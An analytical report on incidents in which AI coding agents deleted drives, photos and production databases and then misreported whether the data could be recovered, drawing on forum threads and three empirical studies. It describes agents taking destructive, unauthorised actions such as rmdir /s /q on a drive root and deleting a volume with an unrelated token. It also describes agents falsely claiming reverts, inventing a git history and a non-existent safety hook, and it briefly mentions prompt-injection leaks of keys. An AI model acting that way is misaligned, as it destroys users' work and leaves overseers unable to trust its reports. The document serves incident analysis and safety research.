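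Microsoft's reference page for `rmdir` describes `/q` differently, as a quiet mode that only stops the command from asking for confirmation before it deletes a folder tree. It works only with `/s`, the flag that makes `rmdir` delete a folder and everything inside it. The page doesn't mention the Recycle Bin, and `rmdir` skips the bin with or without `/q`, as shell deletions normally do.

The agent was right that the files were not in the Recycle Bin, but its reason was false. The error made no practical difference to the user at the time. Later, though, a user who believes the false reason might forbid agents to use `/q` and expect deleted folders to go to the bin. An agent that follows the same rule could run `rmdir /s` without the flag and wrongly assure the user that the files are in the Recycle Bin. An agent's explanation therefore needs checking even when its conclusion is correct.

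Someone scoring agents' statements would mark Antigravity's answer as correct if they compared only its verdict with the state of the files. To find the error in its reason, they would also have to check the documentation.

The `/q` flag may help explain the loss. It suppresses the prompt in which `rmdir /s` names the folder and asks whether the user is sure, and a prompt naming a whole drive might have alarmed someone. When an agent runs the command, though, the prompt may appear where no person sees it, or the agent may answer it. In *Agent wiped D*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor's agent wiped the D: drive instead of deleting one folder. When asked whether they had confirmed the `rmdir /s /q` command, the user said it had run automatically. Cursor replied that the problem was a bug it was tracking.

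An empty Recycle Bin also rules out only one of the places where the files might be.

### Recovery advice after a wiped drive

A thread on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, contains much longer recovery advice from Antigravity. A user reports that on 21 July 2026 they told the agent to stop a process and delete the working folders it had created in that session. In a message the user pasted into the thread, the agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \` instead. The account is unverified and not entirely consistent. In the first post, the user complains that the agent ran the command without asking for confirmation, but in a later one they say it asked for permission so often that they got into the habit of approving.

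The agent's explanation of the accident was mostly accurate. It blamed the backslash, and according to Microsoft's page, a path beginning with a backslash does start at the root of the drive, whatever folder the shell is in. The agent also correctly said that the Recycle Bin was no help because the command prompt had deleted the files directly. But it wrongly concluded from this that disk recovery was "the ONLY way" to get them back, whereas in the December case the conclusion was correct but the reason for it was wrong.

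Later in the same message, the agent told the user to check OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, because it was "very likely" that the Desktop and Documents folders were there. This contradicted the claim that disk recovery was the only way, and it was better advice. In their first post, the user had called the loss total and irreversible. They later wrote that they had recovered most of the files from the cloud, but didn't name the service.

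The rest of the advice was mixed:

- The agent told the user to stop using the computer and turn it off. This is sound, because Windows keeps writing to the disk while it runs.
- It recommended installing recovery software on an external USB drive, which is also sound, since installing it on the damaged drive could overwrite the files it is meant to find.
- It stated that the files were "still physically magnetic" on the hard drive. Nothing in the thread shows that the agent had checked what kind of drive the laptop had. If it was solid-state, TRIM may already have cleared the data.
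- It did not warn that synchronization can carry a deletion into the cloud, in which case the user would have to look in OneDrive's own recycle bin as well as in the normal folders.

This message put the steps in a good order, with shutting the machine down before looking in OneDrive, but a user who stopped reading at "ONLY" might have paid a recovery firm for files that were available from a phone.

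In another unverified report, *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D*, a user describes asking Cursor's agent to clean up a Windows desktop they had moved to a 2-terabyte data drive. Around 2 June 2026, the agent deleted nearly everything except a few development folders. The thread contains no quotes from the agent about recovery. The user ran R-Studio, a recovery program, and saved the results to a different drive. The recovered files had nonzero sizes, but none opened, and a sample photograph contained only zeros.

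Cursor replied that zeros usually mean the data has been overwritten or erased, and that a professional recovery service was the only real chance left. It also suggested connecting the drive to another computer in read-only mode and checking OneDrive, including its recycle bin.

The result is odd for a magnetic hard drive, since the user said nothing had been written to it after the deletion. Some newer magnetic drives accept TRIM commands, which would explain the zeros, but the post doesn't identify the model. Either way, a list of recovered files proves very little until somebody opens a few of them. An agent that ran the same program and reported thousands of files recovered would have falsely reported that the deletion had been undone.

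### The photographs that Apple still had

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he gave it. It then deleted a folder that, by his account, held every photo his wife had taken with her camera over 15 years. AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* dates the incident to 7 February 2026.

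Landymore quotes the agent's message from a screenshot that Davidov posted. The agent wrote that it needed to "stop and be honest" and that it had made a mistake while reorganizing the photos. It said its script had run `rm -rf` on what it treated as a separate, empty folder, which deleted the existing `photos` folder and everything in it. Davidov likewise said the agent tried to rename something and deleted the folder by accident.

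Neither the quoted words nor Davidov's posts show the agent making any claim about recovery, so the case is not an example of a misreport about reversibility unless an unpublished part of the conversation contains one. The damage came from the earlier assumption that the folder was empty. On a Mac, `rmdir` fails if a folder has anything in it, so it would have tested that assumption without risking the files. `rm -rf` deletes full and empty folders alike, without asking for confirmation. The confusion may have arisen because macOS treats `Photos` and `photos` as the same name by default, but nobody has published the script.

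It was Davidov who came close to concluding that the photographs were gone, and he had better reasons than the agents in the other cases. aggregoctt's *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* reproduces his list. The photographs were not in the Trash, because the agent had deleted them through the terminal. They were not in iCloud, Apple's cloud storage, because it had "already synced the new file structure". His wife did not have Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and disk recovery tools could not see anything. (NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* has Time Machine failing, which wrongly suggests that she had a backup.)

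These checks all seem to have been accurate, but the photographs were still recoverable. Davidov called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that retrieves files no longer on iCloud Drive. He wrote that Apple keeps such files for 30 days. Apple had copies only because of synchronization, which had also removed the photographs from the folder where he looked for them.

A complete answer on the day would have been that the owner of the iCloud account could restore the photographs herself from Apple's copies, until about 9 March if the deletion happened on 7 February. Apple's staff only had to tell Davidov where to find the restore feature. Landymore describes it as a return to an earlier backup point, but Davidov's wording suggests a store of recently deleted files, which is safer to use because restoring files from it doesn't undo later work.

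With information about the feature, Cowork could have told Davidov the same thing, which would have been more useful than the apology. It is unknown whether the agent had any way to check what iCloud still held. It was working on a desktop folder, and the feature Apple's staff described belongs to the online account.

Davidov posted while the recovery was still running, writing that he was watching iCloud load "tens of thousands of files". NDTV puts the loss at more than 15,000 photographs. Landymore quotes a later remark that Davidov's wife forgave him before he had worked out how to get them back. That implies he recovered them, but none of the reports gives a final count, so a few may still be missing.

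## PocketOS and other deleted databases that the hosting provider could restore, 2026

In February and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of two small organizations, and each hosting provider restored the data from a copy that its customer could not find. An organization that rents a hosted database may have less control over recovery than Davidov's wife, who could restore her own photographs once Apple's staff had explained where to look, because the last copy of the database can be in storage that only the provider's staff can see.

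### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

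By Crane's account, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the disk attached to a service. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

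When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This was a false belief about the reach of a command, held before the command ran, and the documentation could have corrected it. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and it describes deletion only for whole volumes. (The agent's answer is also a reconstruction, prompted by a question about blame, as Lemkin's agent's was. Crane's post doesn't include the agent's reasoning from before the request.)

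Crane believed the backups had been deleted too, because Railway stored volume backups in the volume itself. He restored the newest copy he could reach, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data from its own infrastructure.

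### How Railway got the data back

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered everything. He credited its chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Cooper confirmed the figure but counted from when he and Crane connected, about two days after the deletion. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In his post, Crane quotes a reply but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Most of the delay apparently came from trying to reach someone who could look for the copy.

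Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can schedule their own backups. Whether or not they do, Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it. As a result, the backups "look[ed] unavailable" in the interface, although the stored data evidently still existed.

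It is unclear which kind of backup Railway used. Cooper mentioned both kinds to ABC News, but a later reply on Railway's forum refers only to a snapshot. Abdelwahab doesn't explicitly credit the disaster backups in his post, though some customers have read it that way, and he doesn't give their age or say how long Railway keeps them. A correct answer on 24 April would have been that Railway's staff could restore the database, for an unknown length of time, from a copy that only they could see. This is R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme.

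### Why the 48-hour window did not apply

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, called a soft delete, but only on its dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway marked it as deleted, e-mailed a restoration link and waited 48 hours before erasing it. The agent used the API, where `volumeDelete` took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had come to rely on the API acting immediately, and Cooper described `volumeDelete` as a legacy request to which Railway had never added the delay.

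Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour undo window and also delayed the deletion of backups. It announced the new window in its 1 May changelog, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab also promised to make it clearer how much access each kind of token grants. In later documentation for its command-line tool, Railway notes that the command for deleting individual files on a volume will not run when an AI agent invokes it.

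The window covers only the deletion of a volume, and a database can disappear in other ways.

| Loss on Railway | Who can restore it | From what, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Volume deleted on the dashboard, or through the API since the change | A workspace administrator, using the e-mailed link | The retained volume, for 48 hours |
| Volume deleted through the API before the change | Railway's staff, if they hold a copy | A backup hidden from the customer, for an unstated time |
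| Tables deleted by a database command | The customer | Backups scheduled beforehand (six days for daily ones), or about four weeks of archived changes if the customer had turned archiving on |
| Volume wiped but not deleted | Probably only the customer | A copy kept outside the volume, because wiping also deletes the volume's backups |

The retention periods come from *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide to protecting databases that run on Postgres, a widely used database system. The distinction between wiping and deleting comes from *Production Data Loss*, a thread by muckenhammer-create (2026), in which a reply offers the 48-hour link for a deleted volume but apparently no equivalent for a wiped one.

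Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy as one in which every action can be undone. In May, the customer docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a database command deleted a business's tables. The customer asked Railway to check the disaster backups, as the customer believed it had done for PocketOS. The reply on the forum was that PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas this volume was intact and the database had run a valid command, which Railway could not roll back without backups that the customer had set up.

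The reply did not explain why an offsite copy made before the command would not still contain the tables. One guess is that the disaster backups follow the live volume closely and so copied the loss too. Even if there was "nothing Railway can do", the data may still have been recoverable, because the customer had saved the database's files before any restart and was trying to recover the tables from Postgres's log of changes. The thread ends before the outcome is known.

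### Who said that the data was gone

In its public statements, the PocketOS agent didn't say whether anyone could recover the data. In the reply that Crane published, it explained which of its rules it had broken and called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Taken literally, that was false in this case, because Railway reversed the deletion. But the agent was describing a type of action, and it didn't mention backups or advise Crane to give up. This is a much weaker example of an agent falsely reporting permanent loss than the Replit case, where the agent specifically ruled out a rollback.

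Railway's documentation had made the stronger claim before the incident. A copy of the API page from 14 April, ten days earlier, warns that the deletion "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Crane relied on another page, Railway's *Backups*, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The agent had deleted the volume rather than wiped it, but the page doesn't mention disaster backups, so Crane had little reason to suspect that a copy remained. The interface then showed no backups, which seemed to confirm the documentation.

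Railway kept describing such deletions as final even after it had reversed one. Abdelwahab announces the recovery and, a few paragraphs later, writes that the old API deleted volumes "with no way to undo it". The changelog of 1 May has "no recovery path". Both phrases make sense if they refer to recovery by customers themselves. The guide to Postgres backups is harder to defend. Its sample backup file is dated 29 July, well after the change, yet it states that if someone deletes a project or volume, "only the offsite logical dumps survive this", meaning copies that the customer has exported. That is prudent advice for someone planning backups but wrong for someone who deleted a volume an hour ago, because the restoration link still works.

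An agent that looks up whether a deletion can be undone, as Replit's agent now must, could therefore wrongly report that the data is permanently lost and cite the provider's own guide as evidence.

There is no record of Railway's staff telling Crane that the data was lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the first contacts "indicated that they were unable to recover" it, but Crane's own post says only that Railway had given no answer. Crane took the silence to mean either that the answer was no or that Railway was scrambling to build a recovery method it did not have. He didn't consider that Railway might already hold a usable copy. Railway's silence was bad service, but it did not give him false information, as a confident no would have.

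Railway did tell another customer that a deletion was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes making the same API call on the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and losing a production database. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup, "even a block-level snapshot". A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, quoted the API documentation, and explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The reply describes the command correctly but doesn't address the question about Railway's own copies. If Abdelwahab is right that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, there may well have been one to check. Nobody has shown that it existed or was recent enough to help, so the reply was premature but not provably false. The thread records no recovery, and Railway's bot later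 marked it as solved.

Crane was therefore the first person to say publicly that PocketOS's data was gone. He wrote that three months of reservations were "gone" and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Both statements were wrong, though the documentation and the interface had given him good grounds for them.

### A snapshot that the AWS console did not show

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught data engineering to more than 100,000 people. In late February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which infrastructure was real and created duplicates (Fortune, 2026).

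According to Quali, a software vendor, Grigorev then noticed the duplicates, stopped the agent and copied the state file from his old machine. The file described the whole production system, so when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, it deleted the database and its automated snapshots.

Grigorev asked Claude where the database was. Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* gives the answer as "Oh, sorry, your database is gone," which is probably a recollection rather than a transcript. It is the closest thing on record to a claim by the agent about recovery in this case. The answer was true of the live database and didn't rule out a surviving copy, but a worried user would probably take "gone" to mean that no copy survived.

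According to Quali, the console for Amazon's database service showed no backups. Its event log listed a backup made at 2 a.m., but clicking on the entry opened nothing. The log was evidence that a backup had existed, but the empty list suggested that it no longer did.

Amazon's staff corrected that impression. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, gives a timeline for 27 February. At about midnight he paid for a faster support plan, and half an hour later support confirmed that Amazon had a snapshot. He spoke to them by phone between 1 and 2 a.m., and they passed the restoration to an internal team. The database was back at about 10 p.m., with 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers alone.

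Amazon confirmed after half an hour that a copy existed, but took most of a day to restore it. Railway went more than 30 hours without confirming whether it had a copy, then restored the data in 30 minutes. Because Amazon answered early, Grigorev could spend the day adding backups and deletion protection instead of rebuilding the courses' records.

### The Supabase database that its owner rebuilt

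A third case, from July 2026, is similar but did not involve the provider. This account is second-hand, from Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*. A developer gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, broad access to a live database on Supabase, a hosted database service, and asked it to fix problems on its own.

About ten minutes in, the agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Prisma uses a scratch copy, called a shadow database, which it empties before replaying past changes. The agent had given the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied every live table.

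The agent reported the wipe honestly, without being asked, and accepted the blame. Adversa AI's account includes no claim by the agent about whether the data could be recovered, so the case provides no evidence on whether agents misreport what can be undone. The developer rebuilt the contents over several hours. Google's Gemini 3.6 recovered 96 pages, and the developer restored some backups and recovered the rest through a connection that lets a model operate the database.

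The developer reported that everything was restored. Adversa AI doesn't explain how anyone checked this, and data pieced together from several places may differ from the original. Adversa AI sells security software for agents, and its article lists Gupta's Gemini CLI files as never recovered, despite his correction, so its details need some caution. The developer described the project as a low-stakes test.

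### What the agent could have reported

Even if the PocketOS agent had stopped after its request to check whether the data was recoverable, it could not have found out from the API's response, the documentation or the list of backups. The response would have indicated success, the documentation described the deletion as permanent, and the interface showed no backup, all of which would have been the same whether or not Railway held a copy at another site. At Amazon, an agent querying the service with Grigorev's credentials would probably have received the same empty list that he saw in the console.

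The agent could have established that neither it nor the customer had a way to restore the data. It could accurately have reported, "I deleted the production volume. I can find no backup that you or I can restore. Railway may hold a copy that neither of us can see. I recommend contacting its staff now with the volume's ID and the time of the deletion." The customer should ask quickly because Railway may delete any hidden copy by a deadline that nobody outside the company knows. Since support staff may answer from the documentation, as they did for antjanlaban, the customer should also ask them to check for copies outside the normal backup system.

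The recoveries at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club do not justify an agent in promising that a hosting provider will restore a deleted database. Both cases became widely known partly because the recoveries were dramatic, while antjanlaban and docrocket-mad were refused in threads that few people read.

"Unknown" is the right answer only when the agent cannot find out whether its action can be undone, and Railway now provides some of that information. In a July 2026 thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer shows the command-line tool listing a deleted volume with the date and time at which Railway will erase it. An agent could read that deadline but could not restore the volume with the tool, because reattaching or browsing the volume fails during the 48 hours before erasure and the only way to restore it is through a link e-mailed to administrators.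 The customer did not know about the link and lost the data, which came from a development database.

The success message still doesn't mention the 48-hour retention window or the link for restoring the data. In August, meirelon wrote in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the tool reported a volume as deleted and the API returned `true`, but the volume stayed on the list. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it until Railway's bot explained the retention window. Given the same output, an agent that relied on the message would report the data as lost while the link still worked. An agent that relied on the list would tell the user that nothing had been deleted, and 48 hours later the user would have no data and an expired link.

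## Coding agents that reported a revert or recovery that had not happened

Replit's agent and Gemini CLI both told users that recoverable data was gone. An agent can also make the opposite error and report that it has undone a mistake whose effects remain.

### The revert in issue 8549

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes at length a GitHub complaint about Claude Code, issue 8549, dated 30 September 2025. A developer had asked the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer told it to add new code and leave all existing code alone, but it changed the application's configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, and the system failed to start.

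When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, which lists changes, showed none. The changes were still there. The developer also complained that the agent had declared the work complete and pushed code before anyone could check it. Separately, the agent added a library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare Workers, which crashed the live application and forced an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours to these problems.

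Al Hasan and Biswas are inconsistent about how much the agent undid. They quote a complaint that the agent "didn't complete the revert", which suggests a partial one, but they write in their own summary that it performed no revert. In either case the agent falsely reported a completed undo, but that mistake is easier to make after a partial revert, because the transcript would contain a real restore command.

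The clean diff may also have been real. Plain `git diff` compares the working files with git's staging area, where git collects changes for the next commit, so it doesn't list changes that have already been staged or committed. This agent pushed code, so somebody had committed at least some of the work. If that commit included the configuration change, `git diff` would have correctly printed nothing. The quoted passages are the developer's summary and don't include the agent's commands, so readers can't tell from them whether the agent made up the result or misread a real one.

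The developer could have exposed the false claim by comparing the file with its version in the last commit before the agent started. If that commit was `a1b2c3d`, the third command in the table makes this comparison.

| Command | What it compares | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | Working files with the staging area | Anything staged or committed |
| `git diff HEAD` | Working files with the latest commit | Anything committed |
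| `git diff a1b2c3d -- wrangler.toml` | The working file with its version from before the agent started | None in this file, if git tracks it |

The developer would have to run the command themselves, because the agent's account of a diff was in doubt. The third command also prints nothing if someone mistypes the file's name, so an empty result is meaningful only if the name is right.

Even a correct revert of `wrangler.toml` would have changed only the developer's copy of the project. Cloudflare applies the configuration when someone deploys the application, so a bad version already live would have stayed live until the next deployment. A diff can therefore be used to check an agent's claim that it reverted the file, but not a claim that it restored the service.

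### Restores from copies that git did not hold

Few other public reports describe in any detail an agent falsely reporting a revert or recovery. Zhong and colleagues summarize each of their 290 reports in one line, and only a handful of these summaries mention such a claim.

In the Codex case, the agent claimed to have restored uncommitted files from git. The user had good reason to doubt this even before looking in the folder, because git holds no copy of files that nobody has committed or staged. If the transcript included `git status` output from before the deletion, the agent had evidence that git held no copy of the lost work, because that command lists untracked and unstaged files.

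The case Zhong and colleagues cite for invented recovery steps is less clear. They write that Claude Code "pulled old files as fake recovery" after deleting a user's unstaged work, which suggests that it ran a real command and got an outdated version. The agent may have been mistaken about what git held. The presence of the files doesn't show that the lost work was restored, so a user has to open one and look for something written that day.

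In some reports, the agent promised safety before a loss or between losses. In one, Claude Code said that a `git reset --hard` was safe. In another, it twice ran the same command on startup and described a safety hook that had never existed. (A hook is a small program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, for instance to block a dangerous command.) A user who believes such a hook exists has little reason to back up their work before the next session.

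According to the summary of that incident, the resets destroyed unpushed commits as well as uncommitted work. The uncommitted edits were probably gone, but the user could probably have recovered the commits from the reflog, git's log of where each branch recently pointed. By default, git keeps reflog entries for discarded commits for 30 days. Although the agent was wrong about the protection, the report of the loss may have overstated the damage to the commits.

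Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that caused a crash and then produced a false git commit history that shifted the blame away from its own changes. The agent made no claim about recovery, but a user looking for an older version to restore could waste time on commits that do not exist. The user could check this by running `git log` themselves.

Real attempts at recovery can add to the damage. Gemini CLI overwrote large files with incomplete fragments, then ran a `git checkout` to recover them, which destroyed more work. Claude Code deleted a project's `.git` folder, including its unpushed commits, then silently discarded all the code during the attempted recovery. If an agent reports only that it ran a recovery command, the user doesn't know whether the command helped.

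### Undo features that failed

The false statement can also come from the harness. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside the VS Code editor, has an editing tool that finds a block of text in a file and replaces it. According to the list by Zhong and colleagues, when the tool could not find a matching block, it emptied the file and falsely reported that it had reverted it.

The model reads that message as the result of its own action. If it then tells the user that the file is unchanged, it is accurately repeating a false record, and comparing agents' reports with their work records, as Yang and colleagues did, would reveal no discrepancy. A more honest model would make the same mistake unless it reopened the file.

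Users reported other failures when they tried to undo an agent's changes themselves:

- Codex overwrote a research document with summaries, and its undo feature did not work.
- Codex truncated a file and lost 3,000 lines. The revert button in VS Code failed, and the user had to piece the file together from the conversation history.
- A corrupted checkpoint store in Cline disabled the revert function in every project on the machine.
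- Cursor's agent deleted much of a project and then crashed, which destroyed the chat history and the checkpoints that the user needed for recovery.

In the last case, an agent could have truthfully said before the crash that checkpoints existed, but this would have been false minutes later.

Checkpoints also cover less than many users probably assume. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues compared the rollback features of six harnesses. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code could roll back only edits made with the harness's built-in tools. Gemini CLI and OpenCode kept a separate, hidden git repository, and Codex had no rollback. Yet shell commands, which don't count as built-in edits, caused 65% of the damage in the reports they collected. If an agent in one of the first three harnesses deleted a file with `rm` and promised that a checkpoint would restore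 it, the promise would be false because the harness had not saved a copy. These features change quickly, so the comparison may already be out of date for some products.

### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected their reports to learn how agents misuse files, as groundwork for YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61. These numbers partly reflect how many people use each product and where they complain, so they don't show which agent is more dangerous.

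The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They recorded consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their definitions, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Many reports don't mention how the agent reacted or whether the user got the files back, so each percentage has its own denominator, which the earlier version of the paper gives. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

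| Question | Reports with a known answer | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | 152 | 68% carried on unaware (103), 21% apologized (32), 11% misstated what had happened (17) |
| Did the user notice? | 201 | 83% at once, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Could anyone recover from the harm? | 180 | 31% easily (56), 29% with effort (52), 17% in part (31), 23% not at all (41) |

The 11% figure is the closest to a measure of false undo reports, but it covers false statements of every kind, about 17 cases in all. Only one of the paper's three examples concerns recovery. The other two are a claim to have fixed bugs and a set of fake test results. The study doesn't give a count of the cases that concern recovery.

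The 11% is not an upper limit either, because an agent that wrongly believes its revert worked might be counted as unaware, even though the user reads the same false sentence. In one report, Copilot erased a file's contents, claimed there had been no problems and told the user to fix the file. A reader could label that as either a lie or unawareness.

The 68% includes attacks in which hidden instructions made an agent leak passwords or keys. An agent fooled in this way will naturally carry on, so the share for accidental deletions alone could be quite different.

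Agents' apologies vary in usefulness. After wiping a drive, Antigravity's agent wrote that it was "absolutely devastated", which gave the user no information about recovery. Codex, which had deleted a project directory four times in one session, said that recovery would depend on the user's backups. This was a reasonable answer because it didn't rule out recovery and directed the user to the backups.

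The study calls the 40% of cases with partial or total loss unrecoverable, though users with partial losses got some of their work back. The labels also depend on what users knew when they wrote. Gupta's first post about Gemini CLI would have counted as a loss of nearly everything, but he later found the files. Some people who posted in the first hour may never have corrected their reports.

The reports are also not all independent, even though the researchers removed duplicates. Two entries appear to describe the same wiped D: drive, one through a Reddit post and one through a later article. Five complaints about Copilot have GitHub issue numbers between 14016 and 14021, so several of them may come from a single user or a single faulty release. The smallest category has only 17 cases, so a few repeats would noticeably inflate its count.

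### Unsupported claims on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, narrowing the set to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those. Two trained annotators agreed closely with the first author on test samples before they labeled the rest. An issue could receive several labels.

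| Label | Issues, out of 547 | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations | 134 | Unauthorized, irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files |
| Deception | 86 | An unsupported claim to have taken an action or investigated something |
| Fabrication | 53 | Forged evidence, such as a fake log |
| False assurance | 50 | A flawed or unverified solution presented with great confidence |

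The labels overlap, so adding up the last three rows would count some issues more than once. The paper uses "deception" to describe what an agent wrote and makes no claim about the agent's intentions.

Issue 8549 is the paper's example of deception. It arguably also belongs under fabrication if the agent produced a fake diff, but not if it ran the wrong comparison and misread the result. The labels therefore depend on details that a user's complaint may not include.

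Some of the 134 destructive operations may not have caused permanent losses. The definition requires the deletion to be irreversible, but reviewers reading a GitHub issue usually have only the user's account. In the paper's main example, which it presents as critical, irreversible harm, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and, by the user's account, 23 days of work. The paper doesn't say whether git or a backup held an earlier version from which the user could have restored the code.

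The researchers excluded six agent frameworks because their issue pages mostly concerned faults in the tools. This makes sense for a study of models, but it may have removed cases like Cline's, in which the tool itself reported a revert that had not happened.

### False reports in ordinary sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 20,574 working sessions from 1,639 repositories. Unlike public complaints, these logs are not limited to problems that people chose to post about. They came from developers who had saved their chat histories in public projects or agreed to share their sessions. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and to discard any that the log did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged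 93% to be genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, the agent misreported the status of its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The study counted only episodes that had already gone wrong, so this figure is not the share of all agent reports that were false. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent also broke an instruction, as in issue 8549.

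Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of episodes over time between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. The rise in share was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or editor sessions taken separately. Some of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate self-reports are more common.

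The damage in these sessions looks far milder than in the public reports. The researchers classed 1,361 of the 1,372 episodes in which the agent damaged code, a project or an outside system as easy to reverse, and only 11 as hard. Zhong and colleagues classed 40% of their publicly reported cases as partial or total losses. Much of the gap is probably because people are more likely to report catastrophes publicly.

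The session logs have the opposite bias. Many were stored inside the project and reached the researchers only because the developer later published them on GitHub. An agent that wiped the whole project could also have deleted the log of the accident. The severity ratings are the least reliable part of the study, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' ratings in only 64% of a test sample.

In one of the 11 severe episodes, a developer wanted to add passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the settings for Amazon Cognito, a service that stores an application's user accounts. According to the developer, the changes destroyed existing user data. The developer reverted the code but still had to recover the lost state by hand. A report that the code was back to normal would therefore have been true even while accounts were still missing.

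### How common each kind of false report is

None of the three papers, by Al Hasan and Biswas, Tang and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues, counts false statements about reversibility separately. The table shows where each kind of false statement would most likely fall under the papers' definitions.

| False report | Zhong and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
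| "I have restored it" | Lie, or unaware if the agent seems to believe it | Deception, or fabrication with forged evidence | Inaccurate self-reporting |
| "You can restore it" | Lie or unaware | False assurance | No clear category |
| "It is gone for good" | Apology, if the agent also says sorry | No clear category | Wrong diagnosis of the project or system |

False reports of a completed undo would easily count in all three studies because they are false claims about work done, but false reports of permanent loss would not. The agent that misled Lemkin about Replit's rollback admitted the deletion and was contrite, so it could well have counted among the 21% that apologized. The figures give some reason to expect false reports of an undo in ordinary use, since agents often claim to have finished work that they have not, but they are almost no help in estimating how often agents wrongly declare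 data lost.

Someone who continues working after an agent falsely reports an undo will often run into the original problem again, such as an application that still fails to start. But someone who is falsely told that data is gone will find out only if they try a recovery anyway, as Lemkin did, or if somebody else finds a copy. Suppose agents made 100 false reports of each kind, and users discovered 80 of the false undos but only 10 of the false losses. If one in ten of those users then posted about it, there would be eight public reports of false undos and one of a false loss.

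Developers who discover that an agent falsely claimed to have undone a change may not report it. They can tell the agent to try again, and if the second attempt works, they have lost only a few minutes. When the loss is serious enough to post about, users tend to lead with the deletion, and a one-line summary may leave out the agent's false claim to have reversed it.

Session logs avoid some of this bias, but they don't always show whether the agent acted. Tang and colleagues discarded 13,778 candidate episodes. In more than a third of them, the extraction model had flagged the agent for not doing something that it could have done outside the visible log. The researchers were right to discard them, but a false claim to have reverted a file also involves something the agent didn't do, so the same rule would remove many real cases unless the developer complained and the log showed the file's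 actual state.

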